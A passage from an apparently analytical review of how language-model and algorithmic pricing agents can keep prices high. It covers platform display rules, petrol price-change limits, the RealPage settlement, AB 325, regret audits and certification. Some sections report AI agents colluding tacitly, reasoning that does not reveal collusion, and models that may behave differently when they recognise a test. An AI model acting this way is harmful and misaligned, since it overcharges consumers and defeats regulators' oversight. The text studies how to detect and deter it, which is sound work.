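Showing only the cheapest seller is less promising. Language models can match a rival's price within a few periods, and two sellers with the same high price would share the visitors.

The finer details of the Q-learning results probably won't carry over to language models. For instance, the best share of visitors to show a single seller depended on how the algorithms learned. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment, the best learned rule matched the bounded rule whenever the two prices were equal. It did better only because it treated some unequal prices differently, which steered Q-learners as they tried prices at random. A language model that tries only a few prices might never try those combinations, so a platform would do better to start with the bounded rule.

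Many of the open models in Tran and Yu's tests did not respond to their rival's price at all. Such a model would lose all its sales under these rules, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to make it start responding. Researchers could test this by adding a display rule to the standard duopoly and running it with and without an explanation of the rule in the prompt.

### Whether the platform wants low prices

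A platform that earns a commission on every sale may prefer high prices. According to the demand formula for the standard duopoly, the dynamic rule's best result would lower revenue per 100 visitors from about 147 to 127 and raise units sold from 88 to 92. A platform that takes a percentage of revenue would lose about 14% of its income per visitor, while one that charges a flat fee per unit would gain about 5%.

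Lower prices might attract enough new visitors to make up the lost revenue. Johnson and colleagues calculate how many the platform would need if it applied the dynamic rule to 70% of visitors. In the standard duopoly, each 1% rise in consumer surplus would have to bring in 2% more visitors to keep revenue steady, which is a large response to expect. If the products were close substitutes, 0.3% more visitors would be enough.

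Whether the platform gains from the rules also depends on sellers' costs. When costs are high, colluding sellers may charge more than the price that maximises revenue, so the platform earns more commission if prices fall. When costs are close to zero, as with downloads, a platform interested only in its commission loses from the rules. The commission also limits how far prices can fall. If the platform takes 15%, a seller with a cost of 1 has to charge 1.18 to break even. The platform could raise its commission after introducing a rule. According to the supplement, buyers might then not gain, even from sellers who compete, but they are certain to gain if the platform gives their surplus at least as much weight as its own income.

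Many platforms also suggest prices to their sellers based on what they know about demand, which can make buyers worse off. In simulations with pricing algorithms, Hickok (2024) found that such suggestions cut consumer surplus by 31% on average. He also proved that when sellers compete or collude in the ordinary way, the platform does best by sharing everything it knows about demand, which is the worst design for buyers.

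Platforms are therefore most likely to adopt a display rule voluntarily if they charge per unit or sell close substitutes to visitors who shop around. A regulator would probably have to require other platforms to adopt the rule and check how they rank their sellers.

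## Evidence from real markets that limit price changes or shared data

Governments have also limited when sellers may raise prices or which of their rivals' data they may use. The evidence comes from human sellers and older pricing software, not from language models. Most of the evidence on limits to price changes concerns petrol stations, and the best-known data limit concerns rented flats.

### Why fast repricing can raise prices without collusion

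*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) examines online retailers, some of which can change prices more often than others and let software respond to rivals automatically. An earlier draft (2019) used hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five major online retailers. In Brown and MacKay's model, sellers choose a rule for responding to rivals' prices instead of a price. Prices can then exceed the ordinary competitive level even though nobody colludes or punishes a rival for past behaviour.

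In the standard duopoly, suppose one seller sets its price once a week and the other can change its price every hour. If the slow seller raises its price, the fast one will soon find it profitable to raise its own. The slow seller therefore loses fewer customers than if both had set their prices at the same time, so it has a reason to charge more. The table, calculated from the demand formula, assumes that the slow seller foresees this response and that both sellers care only about the current week.

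| How the fast seller sets its price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time as its rival (Nash) | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Most profitable reply to its rival's price | 1.64 | 1.54 | 23.7 | 29.5 |
| Always 0.10 below its rival | 1.97 | 1.87 | 28.7 | 38.4 |
| Always equal to its rival | 1.93 | 1.93 | 33.8 | 33.8 |

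In the third row, the fast seller's program always undercuts the slow seller. Surprisingly, this leads the slow seller to charge even more than the monopoly price, because it cannot win customers by cutting its price. The result depends on the slow seller anticipating that it will be undercut. If it treated the fast seller's price as fixed, the two prices would fall to about 1.41 and 1.31. The undercutting program in Bichler and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect on a language model.

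In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) apply the argument to law. They treat these high prices as a consumer harm separate from collusion, which was the focus of most earlier legal scholarship on pricing algorithms. Cartel law is poorly suited to a harm that arises while firms compete.

A limit on price changes could address it by making both sellers set their prices at the same moment and keep them for the same length of time. Neither could then respond to the other within the week, and two sellers who cared only about that week would return to a price of 1.473. Such a limit does much less against patient sellers who avoid cutting prices for fear of a price war. By the delay formula, a price cut would have to go unanswered for years, rather than days, to be worth making.

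### Three ways to limit a petrol station's price changes

Petrol is convenient for studying such limits because stations sell nearly the same product and display their prices. Some of the rules restrict price cuts as well as increases, a difference that matters a great deal for competition.

| Rule | When prices may rise | When prices may fall | When a rival can answer a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, since 2011 | Once a day, at noon | Any time | Immediately |
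| Germany, since April 2026 | Once a day, at noon | Any time | Immediately |
| Western Australia | Once a day | Once a day | The next day |

Under the Austrian and German rules, stations can still retaliate as fast as before. A station that cuts its price at two o'clock can see its rival match the cut minutes later, and neither can raise its price again until noon the next day. The rules also make it low-risk to try a high price. A station that goes too high at noon can cut its price as soon as it sees its rivals' prices, but one that stays too low has to wait a day to raise it. Each station also knows exactly when its rivals will raise their prices.

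In Western Australia, a petrol station that raises its price alone can't lower it again for 24 hours, and one that cuts its price keeps its advantage for just as long. Of the three rules, this one comes closest to simultaneous pricing, which would remove the fast seller's advantage.

Austria has the longest record with a noon rule, but the results are unclear. *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) cites some studies that found benefits for drivers, others that found higher profit margins for oil companies, and a recent one that found no significant effect on prices. Austria also publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations, which gives a station a reason to keep its prices low enough to be listed. Any benefit could therefore come from the list instead of the noon rule.

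Austria tried a stricter version during the 2026 fuel crisis. From 16 March to 12 April, stations could raise prices only on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays (Statement, *Austria Lifts Temporary Restrictions on Fuel Prices*, 2026). With only four weeks of prices, all from wartime, the effect of that change would be hard to isolate.

### Germany's noon rule

Germany introduced its rule on 1 April 2026, after the Iran war drove up fuel prices. Stations had been changing their prices about 20 times a day, and the government wanted drivers to be able to plan. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, could already monitor what happened because stations have had to report every price change to its public database almost immediately since 2013.

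Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, used this database to compare about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the rule began. They measured the retail margin, which is the pump price minus taxes, fees and the wholesale price of fuel in the Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp trading area. For each station, they estimated how far the margin jumped on 1 April, allowing for its earlier trend and, in the fullest version, for weekdays and holidays.

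The margin on petrol rose by 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre, depending on the version of the estimate, with a standard error of about 1.2 cents. With value-added tax, that is about 7 cents at the pump. The increase peaked at roughly 8 cents in the first week, which included Easter, and then settled slightly below 6 cents. For diesel, the estimates were between 2.3 and 3.1 cents, but their standard errors were about 2.5 cents, so there may have been no effect. Diesel margins were already swinging by up to 20 cents before the rule, so a moderate effect would have been hard to detect.

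*Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* reaches a similar result with a different statistical model. It estimates that the rule raised petrol prices by nearly 5 cents and had no discernible effect on diesel prices.

Both studies have to estimate what prices would have been without the rule, because it began at every German station on the same day. Jung and colleagues had no comparison group and only 28 days of data from the middle of an oil crisis, and they call their results preliminary. If something else raised German petrol margins in early April, they would have attributed the increase to the rule. The studies agree, but this is only partly reassuring because both examine the same event.

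Margins also rose more at small and independent stations than at large chains, by about 0.8 cents. Jung and colleagues suggest that large chains were more careful because the authorities were watching them. The introduction says the effect was weaker or absent in eastern Germany, but the paper's estimates show a larger increase in petrol margins there than in the west.

### Coordination, or a safety margin

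Stations could have earned higher margins without coordinating. Claus Ruhe Madsen, transport minister of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, offered a simpler explanation in dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026): stations raise prices sharply at noon to give themselves a buffer for the rest of the day. A station that cannot raise its price again until the next day has to allow for the chance that its costs will rise before then, and it can always lower the price later.

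Fuel tax went up on 1 July after a temporary cut, but a station that waited until then could not raise its price before noon. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), average petrol prices rose by 16.9 cents between 28 June and 1 July, with only 9.6 cents of that on the last day. The authority's data suggest that stations raised prices early partly because of the noon rule, though wholesale prices were also rising.

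The price pattern within each day also fits a buffer better than a stable understanding to keep prices high. According to the Bundeskartellamt, prices jump by about 7.3% at noon, but almost 80% of that increase is gone by 6 p.m., so stations are evidently still undercutting each other every afternoon. They could still be coordinating on the size of the noon jump, which would raise the average margin by starting each day's competition from a higher price.

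### What drivers and stations did with the rule

The rule made prices more predictable. Stations now change their prices just under eight times a day, and the cheapest time is shortly before noon. A driver who can choose when to fill up may therefore pay less than before, even if the average posted price is higher. The public data contain no sales volumes, so Jung and colleagues could not calculate what drivers paid.

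Drivers who cannot choose when to refuel do worse. Newswav's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* cites figures from the motoring association ADAC showing that the day's highest and lowest prices differ by an average of 14.6 cents for E10 petrol and 18.4 cents for diesel. Justus Haucap, one of the economists behind the margin study, says some stations have also changed their opening hours because night-time sales have become less profitable.

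Compliance was good but far from perfect. Newswav's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* describes an analysis that found about 17,000 price rises outside the permitted time by 11 May, at 2,995 of 15,240 stations. Counting each station on each day separately, stations broke the rule at most 3% of the time. Some early violations were technical errors. dpa-AFX's *Hessen verfolgt gut 10.000 Verdachtsfälle bei 12-Uhr-Tankregel* reports that the state of Hesse alone was pursuing 10,813 suspected cases from April to October but had opened only 54 proceedings for fines.

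These figures show that an authority can detect a violation of a price-change limit from the time of the change alone, without knowing the seller's costs, its prompt or the competitive price. An online marketplace could go further and reject price changes submitted at the wrong time, which would make the limit easy to enforce against a pricing agent.

A limit that is easy to enforce does not help buyers if it raises prices. By September 2026, ADAC and independent stations were calling for the rule to be abolished, and Schleswig-Holstein had brought a motion to abolish it to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. The rule was still in force in late November, when the federal government was planning to add a cap on fuel prices from January 2027. The cap would equal the purchase cost plus a fixed margin and value-added tax.

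dpa-AFX's *Spritpreisdeckel spart nur ein paar Euro im Jahr* (2026) reports the research institute RWI's estimate of what that cap would have done if it had already applied. Since the noon rule began, prices had exceeded the cap at some point on about three quarters of the station-days studied, but only 8 to 10% of the time. The cap would mostly have trimmed the peak after noon, lowering average prices by no more than 0.65 cents a litre, assuming stations did not change their behaviour.

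### A full day's price lock in Western Australia

In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos used many years of prices from every petrol station in Perth, the capital of Western Australia, to show that the stations learned to coordinate. The stations did so even though the state's rule prevents them from answering a price cut until the next day, which should make undercutting more attractive than it is under the German rule.

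They found that BP, the largest chain, gradually led its rivals into a weekly pricing routine. BP experimented with the timing of its price increases until rivals could predict them. Stations came to raise their prices on the same day each week and then lower them in small, regular steps. Competition weakened and margins grew. The stations did not need to talk to each other, because each could see from the published prices whether the others had followed.

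The daily lock slowed every move in this process, but each station only needed to know what its rivals had charged the day before. A station that raised its price alone lost customers for one day, which a large chain could afford in the hope of earning higher margins for years. The public price record may even have helped stations coordinate, because it showed a leader's signal to every rival in the city.

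Byrne and de Roos explain how stations came to coordinate under the rule, but not how the rule affected prices. Without it, stations might have coordinated sooner, later or not at all. Their study does show that a one-day price lock is not enough to prevent coordination.

Simulations with language models support the same conclusion. In the standard duopoly, sellers already set prices simultaneously and cannot change them until the next round, yet several models still overcharged. Requiring real pricing agents to set prices simultaneously once a day would therefore recreate the conditions in which researchers first found the problem. The rule could still remove any additional overcharge caused by one seller repricing faster than another, an effect these simulations leave out.

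### The RealPage settlement

A regulator can instead restrict the data used to set prices, without limiting when prices change. The most prominent attempt is the US settlement with RealPage, which estimates that it has at least 80% of the market for landlords' rent-setting software.

In the complaint reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the government and several states allege that competing landlords sent RealPage private data every day, including rents in signed leases, discounts and future vacancies. The software used this data to recommend rents to the same landlords' rivals. The complaint quotes RealPage telling a landlord that rivals' data could reveal a chance for "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase". It also alleges that the landlords knew they were pooling data, which allows cartel law to apply.

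The Justice Department filed the proposed judgment in November 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *DOJ Clamps Down on RealPage's Rent-Hiking Algorithm Shenanigans*, the judgment would bar the software from using nonpublic data from competing properties when recommending a rent for a particular property. RealPage could train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.

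The other terms the Justice Department lists require the company to remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned competing users' prices, end market surveys that collect sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

The 12-month limit keeps landlords from using the data to punish a rival for cutting rent, because they would learn of the cut too late. A model can still learn from old data how rents tend to move and how tenants respond, which may be useful for legitimate pricing. But if the data came from a market in which landlords were already holding rents up, the model could also learn that high rents rarely lose many tenants, and it could keep setting high rents despite the ban on current data.

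What landlords may enter into the software is also in dispute. In its *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked the Justice Department how much "Owner Inputted Data" RealPage may still use when it recommends rents, and why using competitors' data this way would be consistent with the settlement's goals. This matters because, according to the complaint, one of RealPage's older products relied mainly on landlords to enter data about their competitors.

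The settlement's data limits do not cover publicly advertised rents. They bind RealPage, but not a landlord who asks a language model to read local listings and suggest a rent. Fish and colleagues' agents had none of the private data that the settlement restricts, so the same limits would not have affected their markets.

### California's AB 325

California's law AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It regulates the "common pricing algorithm", which section 16729 of the California Business and Professions Code defines as any methodology that two or more persons use and that uses competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends.

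The definition is broad because it does not distinguish between public and nonpublic competitor data, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. A program that collects posted prices from rivals' websites can therefore count as a common pricing algorithm. Two competitors who give the same commercial language model each other's posted prices might also meet the definition, although a court would have to decide whether sharing a general-purpose model is enough.

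But using such an algorithm is not illegal in itself. Neither prohibition applies if each firm chooses its agent independently, follows its recommendations freely and has no agreement with the other. AB 325 thus covers visible prices, unlike the RealPage data terms, but not tacit collusion between independent agents.

The bill as introduced (California Legislature, 2025) would have banned any pricing algorithm that used or was trained on nonpublic competitor data, whether or not there was an agreement. The enacted section does not include that ban, which would not have covered posted prices.

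The law may make more difference in court, because a separate provision makes it easier to start a case. As the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight (2026) quotes it, a complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and does not need to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Plaintiffs could therefore get further before a judge dismisses the case, and might obtain prompts, logs and contracts from the defendants. To win, they would still have to prove an agreement or coercion.

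### German stations that adopted pricing software

The German petrol market shows why it matters when limits on shared data leave out visible prices. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied this market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. By then, every station could look up its rivals' current prices in the public database, so stations didn't need to pool private data.

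No public list of the stations that used the software existed, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its price. Stations that adopt may differ from those that do not, so the researchers also used each brand's overall move towards the software to predict which of its stations would adopt.

Margins rose at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but not at adopting stations without any. The increase is therefore unlikely to have come only from the software getting better at judging what drivers would pay, since stations without competitors would have gained from that too. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only once all of them had adopted the software.

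This fits the explanation that programs learn to avoid undercutting each other and that a rival without software disrupts them. It fits less well with the fast and slow sellers in the table, where both prices rise as soon as one seller becomes faster. But stations without software were also changing prices several times a day, so the first adopter may not have become much faster.

The study is the best field evidence that pricing programs of that time could raise prices when they competed with each other. But it covers only dedicated pricing software, and the researchers inferred which stations had adopted it, so they may have misclassified some. The study also cannot show how the programs worked internally or whether they would have punished a price cut.

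The RealPage data terms would not clearly have stopped this, because the rivals' prices were public. Nor would AB 325, because it would require an agreement or coercion. A rule on the timing of price changes could apply, and one, the noon rule, has been in force since April 2026. But Jung and colleagues compared stations by brand size and region, not by whether they used pricing software. Repeating their analysis with Assad and colleagues' method of identifying software adopters would show whether the rule affected software and human pricing differently.

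### What each kind of evidence can establish

Field studies capture responses that a simulation leaves out unless its designer thinks to include them. In the standard simulated duopoly, customers cannot wait until the next morning to buy, and sellers cannot shorten their opening hours or raise prices ahead of a tax increase. In Germany, drivers and fuel stations could respond in these ways within weeks, and some of their responses changed who gained from the rule. Field data also show how often sellers break a rule and how seriously the authorities pursue them.

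Field studies lack a known competitive price, so a margin that rises by 6 cents may have moved away from the competitive level or may have started below it. Researchers also cannot rerun April 2026 without the noon rule, or force one station to cut its price while everything else stays the same. In a simulation they can do both, and they can calculate the Nash price exactly. They can also test rules on language models before many real sellers use those models.

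The petrol rules suggest a simulation in which each period of the standard duopoly becomes a day of 24 hours, with some customers arriving every hour. The same language-model agents would set prices under four conditions: both free to change prices every hour, only one free to do so, both limited to one increase at noon but free to cut at any hour, and both locked for the whole day. Comparing the first two conditions would test whether a difference in speed raises prices, and comparing the last two would test whether restricting cuts as well as increases affects them. Some customers should be able to wait for a lower price, since that is the main benefit of a predictable price cycle.

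If one of the limits worked in that test, a marketplace could introduce it in some product categories before others. Researchers could then use the categories still without the limit as a comparison group, which Germany's nationwide start made impossible.

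## Audits and certification of pricing agents

A time stamp is enough to show that a petrol station raised its price at a forbidden hour. It is harder to show that a pricing agent is not competing, because that depends on what the seller would have earned at prices it did not charge. An authority could analyse the agent's past prices and sales, inspect sellers at random and penalise those that overcharge, or test the agent in simulated markets before a firm may use it. Lee and Park found that the agent's written reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion, although reading it would be simpler than these methods.

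### Measuring the profit a seller passed up

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing each seller's own records. They measure the seller's swap regret, or regret for short, which could also serve as a training goal. It is how much more the seller would have earned per period by consistently replacing one price with another while its rivals' prices stayed the same:

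$$R=\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,q_t(\sigma(p_t))-(p_t-c)\,q_t(p_t)\Big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the price the seller charged in period $t$, $c$ is its unit cost, and $q_t(p)$ is the units it would have sold in that period at price $p$. The rule $\sigma$ gives a replacement for each price the seller used, and the formula uses the most profitable such rule.

Suppose the two sellers in the standard duopoly both charge the monopoly price of 1.925 in half of all periods and the Nash price of 1.473 in the other half. Either seller would have earned 7.4 more in each of the monopoly-price periods by charging 1.66 instead. It could not have earned more in the other periods by changing its price, so its regret averages 3.7 per period.

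The table, calculated from the demand formula, gives the regret when both sellers keep the same price throughout. The last column gives the unit cost at which that price would be the competitive price. The true unit cost is 1.

| Price both sellers hold | Regret per period | Cost at which the price would be competitive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.60 | 0.5 | 1.14 |
| 1.70 | 1.7 | 1.26 |
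| 1.80 | 3.7 | 1.38 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 7.4 | 1.53 |

At a steady price, regret equals the gain from undercutting, which also determines how patient sellers must be to collude. A seller that keeps passing up this gain may expect retaliation, or it may charge a high price out of habit and never have tried a lower one. The audit flags the seller in either case, which is useful with language models because most of those that Tran and Yu tested did not retaliate against a price cut.

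The audit is less sensitive to moderate overcharging. Sellers that price at 1.70 keep 71% of the extra monopoly profit, but their regret is less than a quarter of what it is at the monopoly price, so a lenient limit on regret would let them pass.

Hartline and colleagues quote a 1988 ruling in which Judge Breyer explained why courts don't forbid firms from considering their competitors' likely reactions when they set prices. He asked how a court could order a firm to ignore those reactions. A limit on regret is close to such an order, but a seller can obey it whatever its rivals do, because some learning algorithms have regret that shrinks towards zero in any market.

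Because the formula allows a different replacement for each price, it can detect missed profit that a comparison with the best fixed price would not. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Under competition they would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose instead that both charge 0.66, except that the first seller recognises customers who value both products at no more than 0.50 and charges them 0.30. No single price would have earned the first seller more than this mixture, so it passes a comparison with the best fixed price. But it would have earned about 8% more from the customers it charged 0.66 if it had charged them 0.60.

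### How the audit works and how much data it needs

The auditor doesn't need the demand formula, the rivals' records or the competitive price, all of which are hard to obtain in a real market. The audit has four steps:

1. For every period, the seller records the probability with which its algorithm would choose each price, the price it drew and the number of units it sold.
2. The auditor estimates sales at other prices. It divides the sales at the chosen price by the probability of that price, and enters zero for every other price. If the algorithm chooses 1.60 one time in twenty, sales at 1.60 count twentyfold when they occur, and the average over many periods comes out right.
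3. The auditor calculates the regret for every unit cost that the seller could plausibly have, and keeps the lowest result.
4. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is within the limit.

The margin counts against the seller, so a firm cannot pass by supplying too little data. The number of periods that guarantees a reliable verdict is

$$T=2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\Big)\Big(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+1\Big)^2,$$

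where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ is the highest of them, $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of error and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability with which the algorithm chooses any price. A seller with regret of at most $r$ per potential customer then passes, and one with at least $2r$ fails, each with probability $1-\alpha$.

If an agent chooses each of ten prices from 1.10 to 2.00 at least 1% of the time, the formula gives about 170 billion periods for a 5% probability of error and a target regret of 2 per 100 customers. At one price per second, that is more than 5,000 years. The random prices would also cost a competing seller about 3% of its profit.

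The formula gives a sufficient number of periods, and a sharper test might need far fewer. But the margin of error comes from the same calculation, so in this example even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would fail until it had recorded about 42 billion periods.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, acknowledge that the audit needs a lot of data and suggest using it in online markets with very frequent transactions. In their simulation, pricing algorithms ran for a million periods and chose a random price 1% of the time. The formula gives a margin of error of about 150 for those runs, while the regret to be detected was about 0.012. The researchers left the margin out when they compared their estimates with a limit. The estimates followed the true regret closely enough to be useful, so a less cautious margin might make the audit practical.

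The 2025 paper also removes the requirement that the agent sometimes choose each possible price. For a price the agent never chose, the auditor assumes the worst case for the seller: sales would have been as high as at the next lower price the agent did choose, or every customer would have bought if there was no lower one.

The change barely helps language-model agents that settle on one price. Suppose an agent charges 1.473 in every period and the highest possible price is 2.00. The auditor has to assume the agent would have sold the same 47.1 units at 2.00, which puts its regret at almost 25 per period. Even an agent that competes perfectly would fail the audit by a wide margin unless it kept varying its price.

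A language model also normally returns a price without the probabilities of the other prices it could have chosen. The refined method can estimate these probabilities by counting how often the agent chose each price within a period, provided its behaviour changes slowly. Hartline and colleagues do not yet have a test for this condition.

### High prices that pass and low prices that fail

The audit accepts any plausible cost, so a seller that charges too much can still pass if its price would be competitive at a higher plausible cost. In the standard duopoly, two sellers charging the monopoly price would show no regret if the auditor considered a unit cost of 1.53 plausible.

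A seller charging above-competitive prices can pass an audit without anyone lying. In the 2025 simulation, two Q-learning sellers had unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20. In most of the 100 runs they settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive outcome of 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012, double the example limit of 0.006. If the auditor allowed for costs of up to 0.30, the estimate fell to 0.003 and the seller passed.

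Hartline and colleagues suggest that authorities investigate what costs are reasonable in each industry, and that suppliers of pricing software log the cost each client enters. A language-model agent's prompt usually contains that cost. A firm could enter an inflated cost, but the authority could compare it with the firm's invoices.

Sellers can also pass the audit by ignoring information that would lead them to lower their prices. A hotel may know which nights will be quiet but charge the same price all week. If that price is the best single price for the week, the audit finds no regret.

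An authority also has to audit every seller in the market. Hartline and colleagues cite a proof that one seller can lead a second to high prices even though the second seller's regret disappears. The first seller would fail the audit, but an authority that audited only the second would find nothing wrong.

Some honest sellers will fail the audit, because bad pricing also produces regret. When an antitrust instruction led GPT-5-mini agents to charge 1.044, far below the competitive price, each could have earned about 5.7 more per period by charging more. That regret is larger than when two sellers overcharge at 1.80. An authority concerned only with overcharging could limit the count to replacements that lower the price.

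Hartline and colleagues answer that a firm has no good business reason to use an algorithm that optimises badly. This is reasonable for specialised pricing software but less convincing for a small merchant who asks a chatbot for prices, because the merchant may not know that the chatbot optimises badly.

### Random inspection and the size of the penalty

An authority that cannot examine every seller continuously could inspect a few at random. An inspector who visits a firm can establish its costs from its invoices, which addresses the biggest weakness of the statistical audit, its lack of cost data. The penalty has to be large enough to deter collusion despite the low chance of inspection in any period.

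In the standard duopoly, monopoly pricing gains each seller 11.45 per period. If an authority has a 2% chance of inspecting each seller in every period and always recognises overcharging, a penalty of $F$ costs a colluding seller $0.02F$ per period on average. This average cost exceeds the gain only if $F$ is more than about 573.

| Chance of inspection per period | Penalty needed | In periods of competitive profit |
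|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,145 | 51 |
| 2% | 573 | 26 |
| 5% | 229 | 10 |
| 10% | 115 | 5 |
| 25% | 46 | 2 |

Mistakes by the inspectors raise the penalty and impose part of it on honest sellers. Let $d$ be the probability that an inspection exposes a seller that overcharges, and $f$ the probability that it wrongly condemns one that competes. What deters a seller is the difference between the two, so the penalty has to satisfy

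$$0.02\,(d-f)\,F>11.45.$$

With $d=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, the penalty rises to about 674. An honest seller then loses 0.67 per period on average, or 3% of its profit. This loss falls entirely on the honest sellers that inspectors wrongly condemn, each of which loses 30 periods of profit at once. If the false-alarm rate $f$ rises to 20%, the penalty has to be 818, and honest sellers lose an average of 15% of their profit. A second, independent examination before any penalty would help, provided it did not clear too many guilty sellers.

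Raising the penalty beyond what a seller can pay does not increase deterrence. If a seller can pay at most 200, a 2% chance of inspection costs it at most 4 per period on average, and colluding remains profitable. The authority would have to inspect such a seller in at least 5.7% of periods to make colluding unprofitable.

The authority could instead make the penalty depend on how long the seller has overcharged, by making it repay its gain of 11.45 for each period since its last inspection. With a 2% chance of inspection in each period, 50 periods pass between inspections on average, so the average penalty would be 573, the same as the flat one. But a seller inspected after five periods would owe only 57, which it could pay from what it had gained.

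However, a seller that values the future less than the present will discount a later repayment. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, repaying the gain at the next inspection weighs only 29% as much as losing it today. The authority would therefore have to charge interest. It would also need the seller's past prices and costs, so the seller would have to keep records that it could not alter afterwards.

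No published experiment seems to have tested random audits of language-model sellers. The closest is Garra's test of expected damages, which deducted the damages in every period.

The difference could matter a great deal to a language model. With a 2% chance of inspection, about 13% of the 100-period histories that agents see in the standard experiments would contain no penalty at all. An agent that learned only from such a history would have no reason to lower its price. After an inspection, an agent would see one very large loss and might not connect it with its price. One of Garra's agents blamed its rival for a much smaller deduction. An experiment could run the standard duopoly with a 2% chance of inspection and a penalty of 600, once with the rule explained in the prompt and once without.

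### Approval before use

Customers may already have overpaid by the time an audit or inspection begins. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues argue that a firm should have to obtain approval before it lets an AI reasoning agent make market decisions. They start from two ways to check an algorithm for collusion that the economist Joseph Harrington identified in 2018: examining how it works inside and simulating how it behaves. They conclude that only simulation remains, because neither the firm's prompt nor the agent's reasoning is good evidence of collusion. They would presume that a firm using such an agent intends to collude, and would require the firm to show that the agent does not undermine competition.

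They do not design a complete test, but they set out what it would need:

- The test markets must stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train a model to pass them.
- The score must come from the prices and profits that the agent achieves, not from its stated intentions. Low profits are not enough, and prices must be close to the Nash level. In their own experiments, the small DeepSeek model earned no more than competitive profits while charging 2.07, so a test based only on profits would have approved it.
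- The agent must face varied opponents, including copies of itself and programs known to collude or compete.
- Approval must apply to a fixed prompt template. Extra instructions, further training or steering of the model's activations would void it, much as altering a product can void its safety certificate.

Testing pricing agents against varied opponents matters. One of Tran and Yu's models had learned to charge high prices against the copying program, and a test with only identical agents would have missed this.

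With varied opponents, however, the certifier can no longer compare every price with 1.473. If the opponent keeps charging the monopoly price, the most profitable reply is 1.66, and an agent that charges 1.66 is competing as hard as a profit-maximising seller should. Regret would be a better score, because it compares the agent's price with the best reply to each opponent. The certifier wrote the demand formula, so it can calculate regret exactly and would not need billions of periods.

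An audit would need enough runs to catch an agent that overcharges only occasionally. If an agent overcharges in one run out of ten, there is a 12% chance that 20 runs will all look competitive. With 44 runs, the chance falls to about 1%. The runs should also start from different prices, including high ones.

The scope of a certificate is also difficult to choose. Riemer and colleagues contrast narrow approval, for one product, prompt, price scale and region, with broad approval of a model for many uses. Steering worked across several models and price scales, which they consider encouraging for broad approval. But the evidence from unsteered models is less favourable, since a change of units alone shifted prices in most of Tran and Yu's comparisons. Approval for a market with prices around 1.50 would therefore be weak evidence of how a model would behave in one with prices around 15.

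A fixed template also rules out some ordinary ways of using these agents. Software that keeps rewriting the prompt, as in Tian's experiments, would void the approval with every revision. Many agents write notes to themselves that affect their later prices, and the proposal does not specify whether those notes count as a change to the prompt. A certifier could allow such notes if the agent also wrote its own notes during the test and the test ran long enough for them to affect its prices.

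### The case against certification

Hartline and colleagues reject testing before use as a way to regulate pricing algorithms. An agent in a real market receives far more varied information than a regulator can simulate, and it may collude only in situations the test leaves out. They cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who observed that testing can show that a program has errors but never that it has none. They also cite Volkswagen, whose cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but not on the road. Language models may likewise behave differently when they recognise a test.

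Riemer and colleagues also respond to the objection about unrealistic markets. They say it would apply to any finding from a simulation, and that nobody can measure collusion in a real market because the demand formula is unknown. The statistical audit partly answers the second point, since it estimates a seller's forgone profit without a demand formula, but it needs enormous amounts of data. Riemer and colleagues also argue that simple markets probably understate the problem, because real markets have stable competitors and predictable seasons that make coordination easier. Adding noise to their simulation did not reduce collusion.

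That is some support, but real markets also have changing costs, new competitors and customers who wait for a better price. A test market has to reproduce the agent's actual data feed, because the feed made a large difference to prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments. If it does, a failed test is good evidence of a problem, but a pass is weaker evidence that there is none, and the authority would still have to check what the agent does in use.

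Riemer and colleagues respond to the objection that certification holds software to a stricter standard than people. They argue that equal treatment would be "regulatory abdication, not neutrality", because tacit collusion is hard for people. But the petrol stations in Perth learned to coordinate without any such software, which weakens this argument. A more practical reason to treat software differently is that an authority can copy an agent and run it a thousand times before deciding, which it cannot do with a manager.

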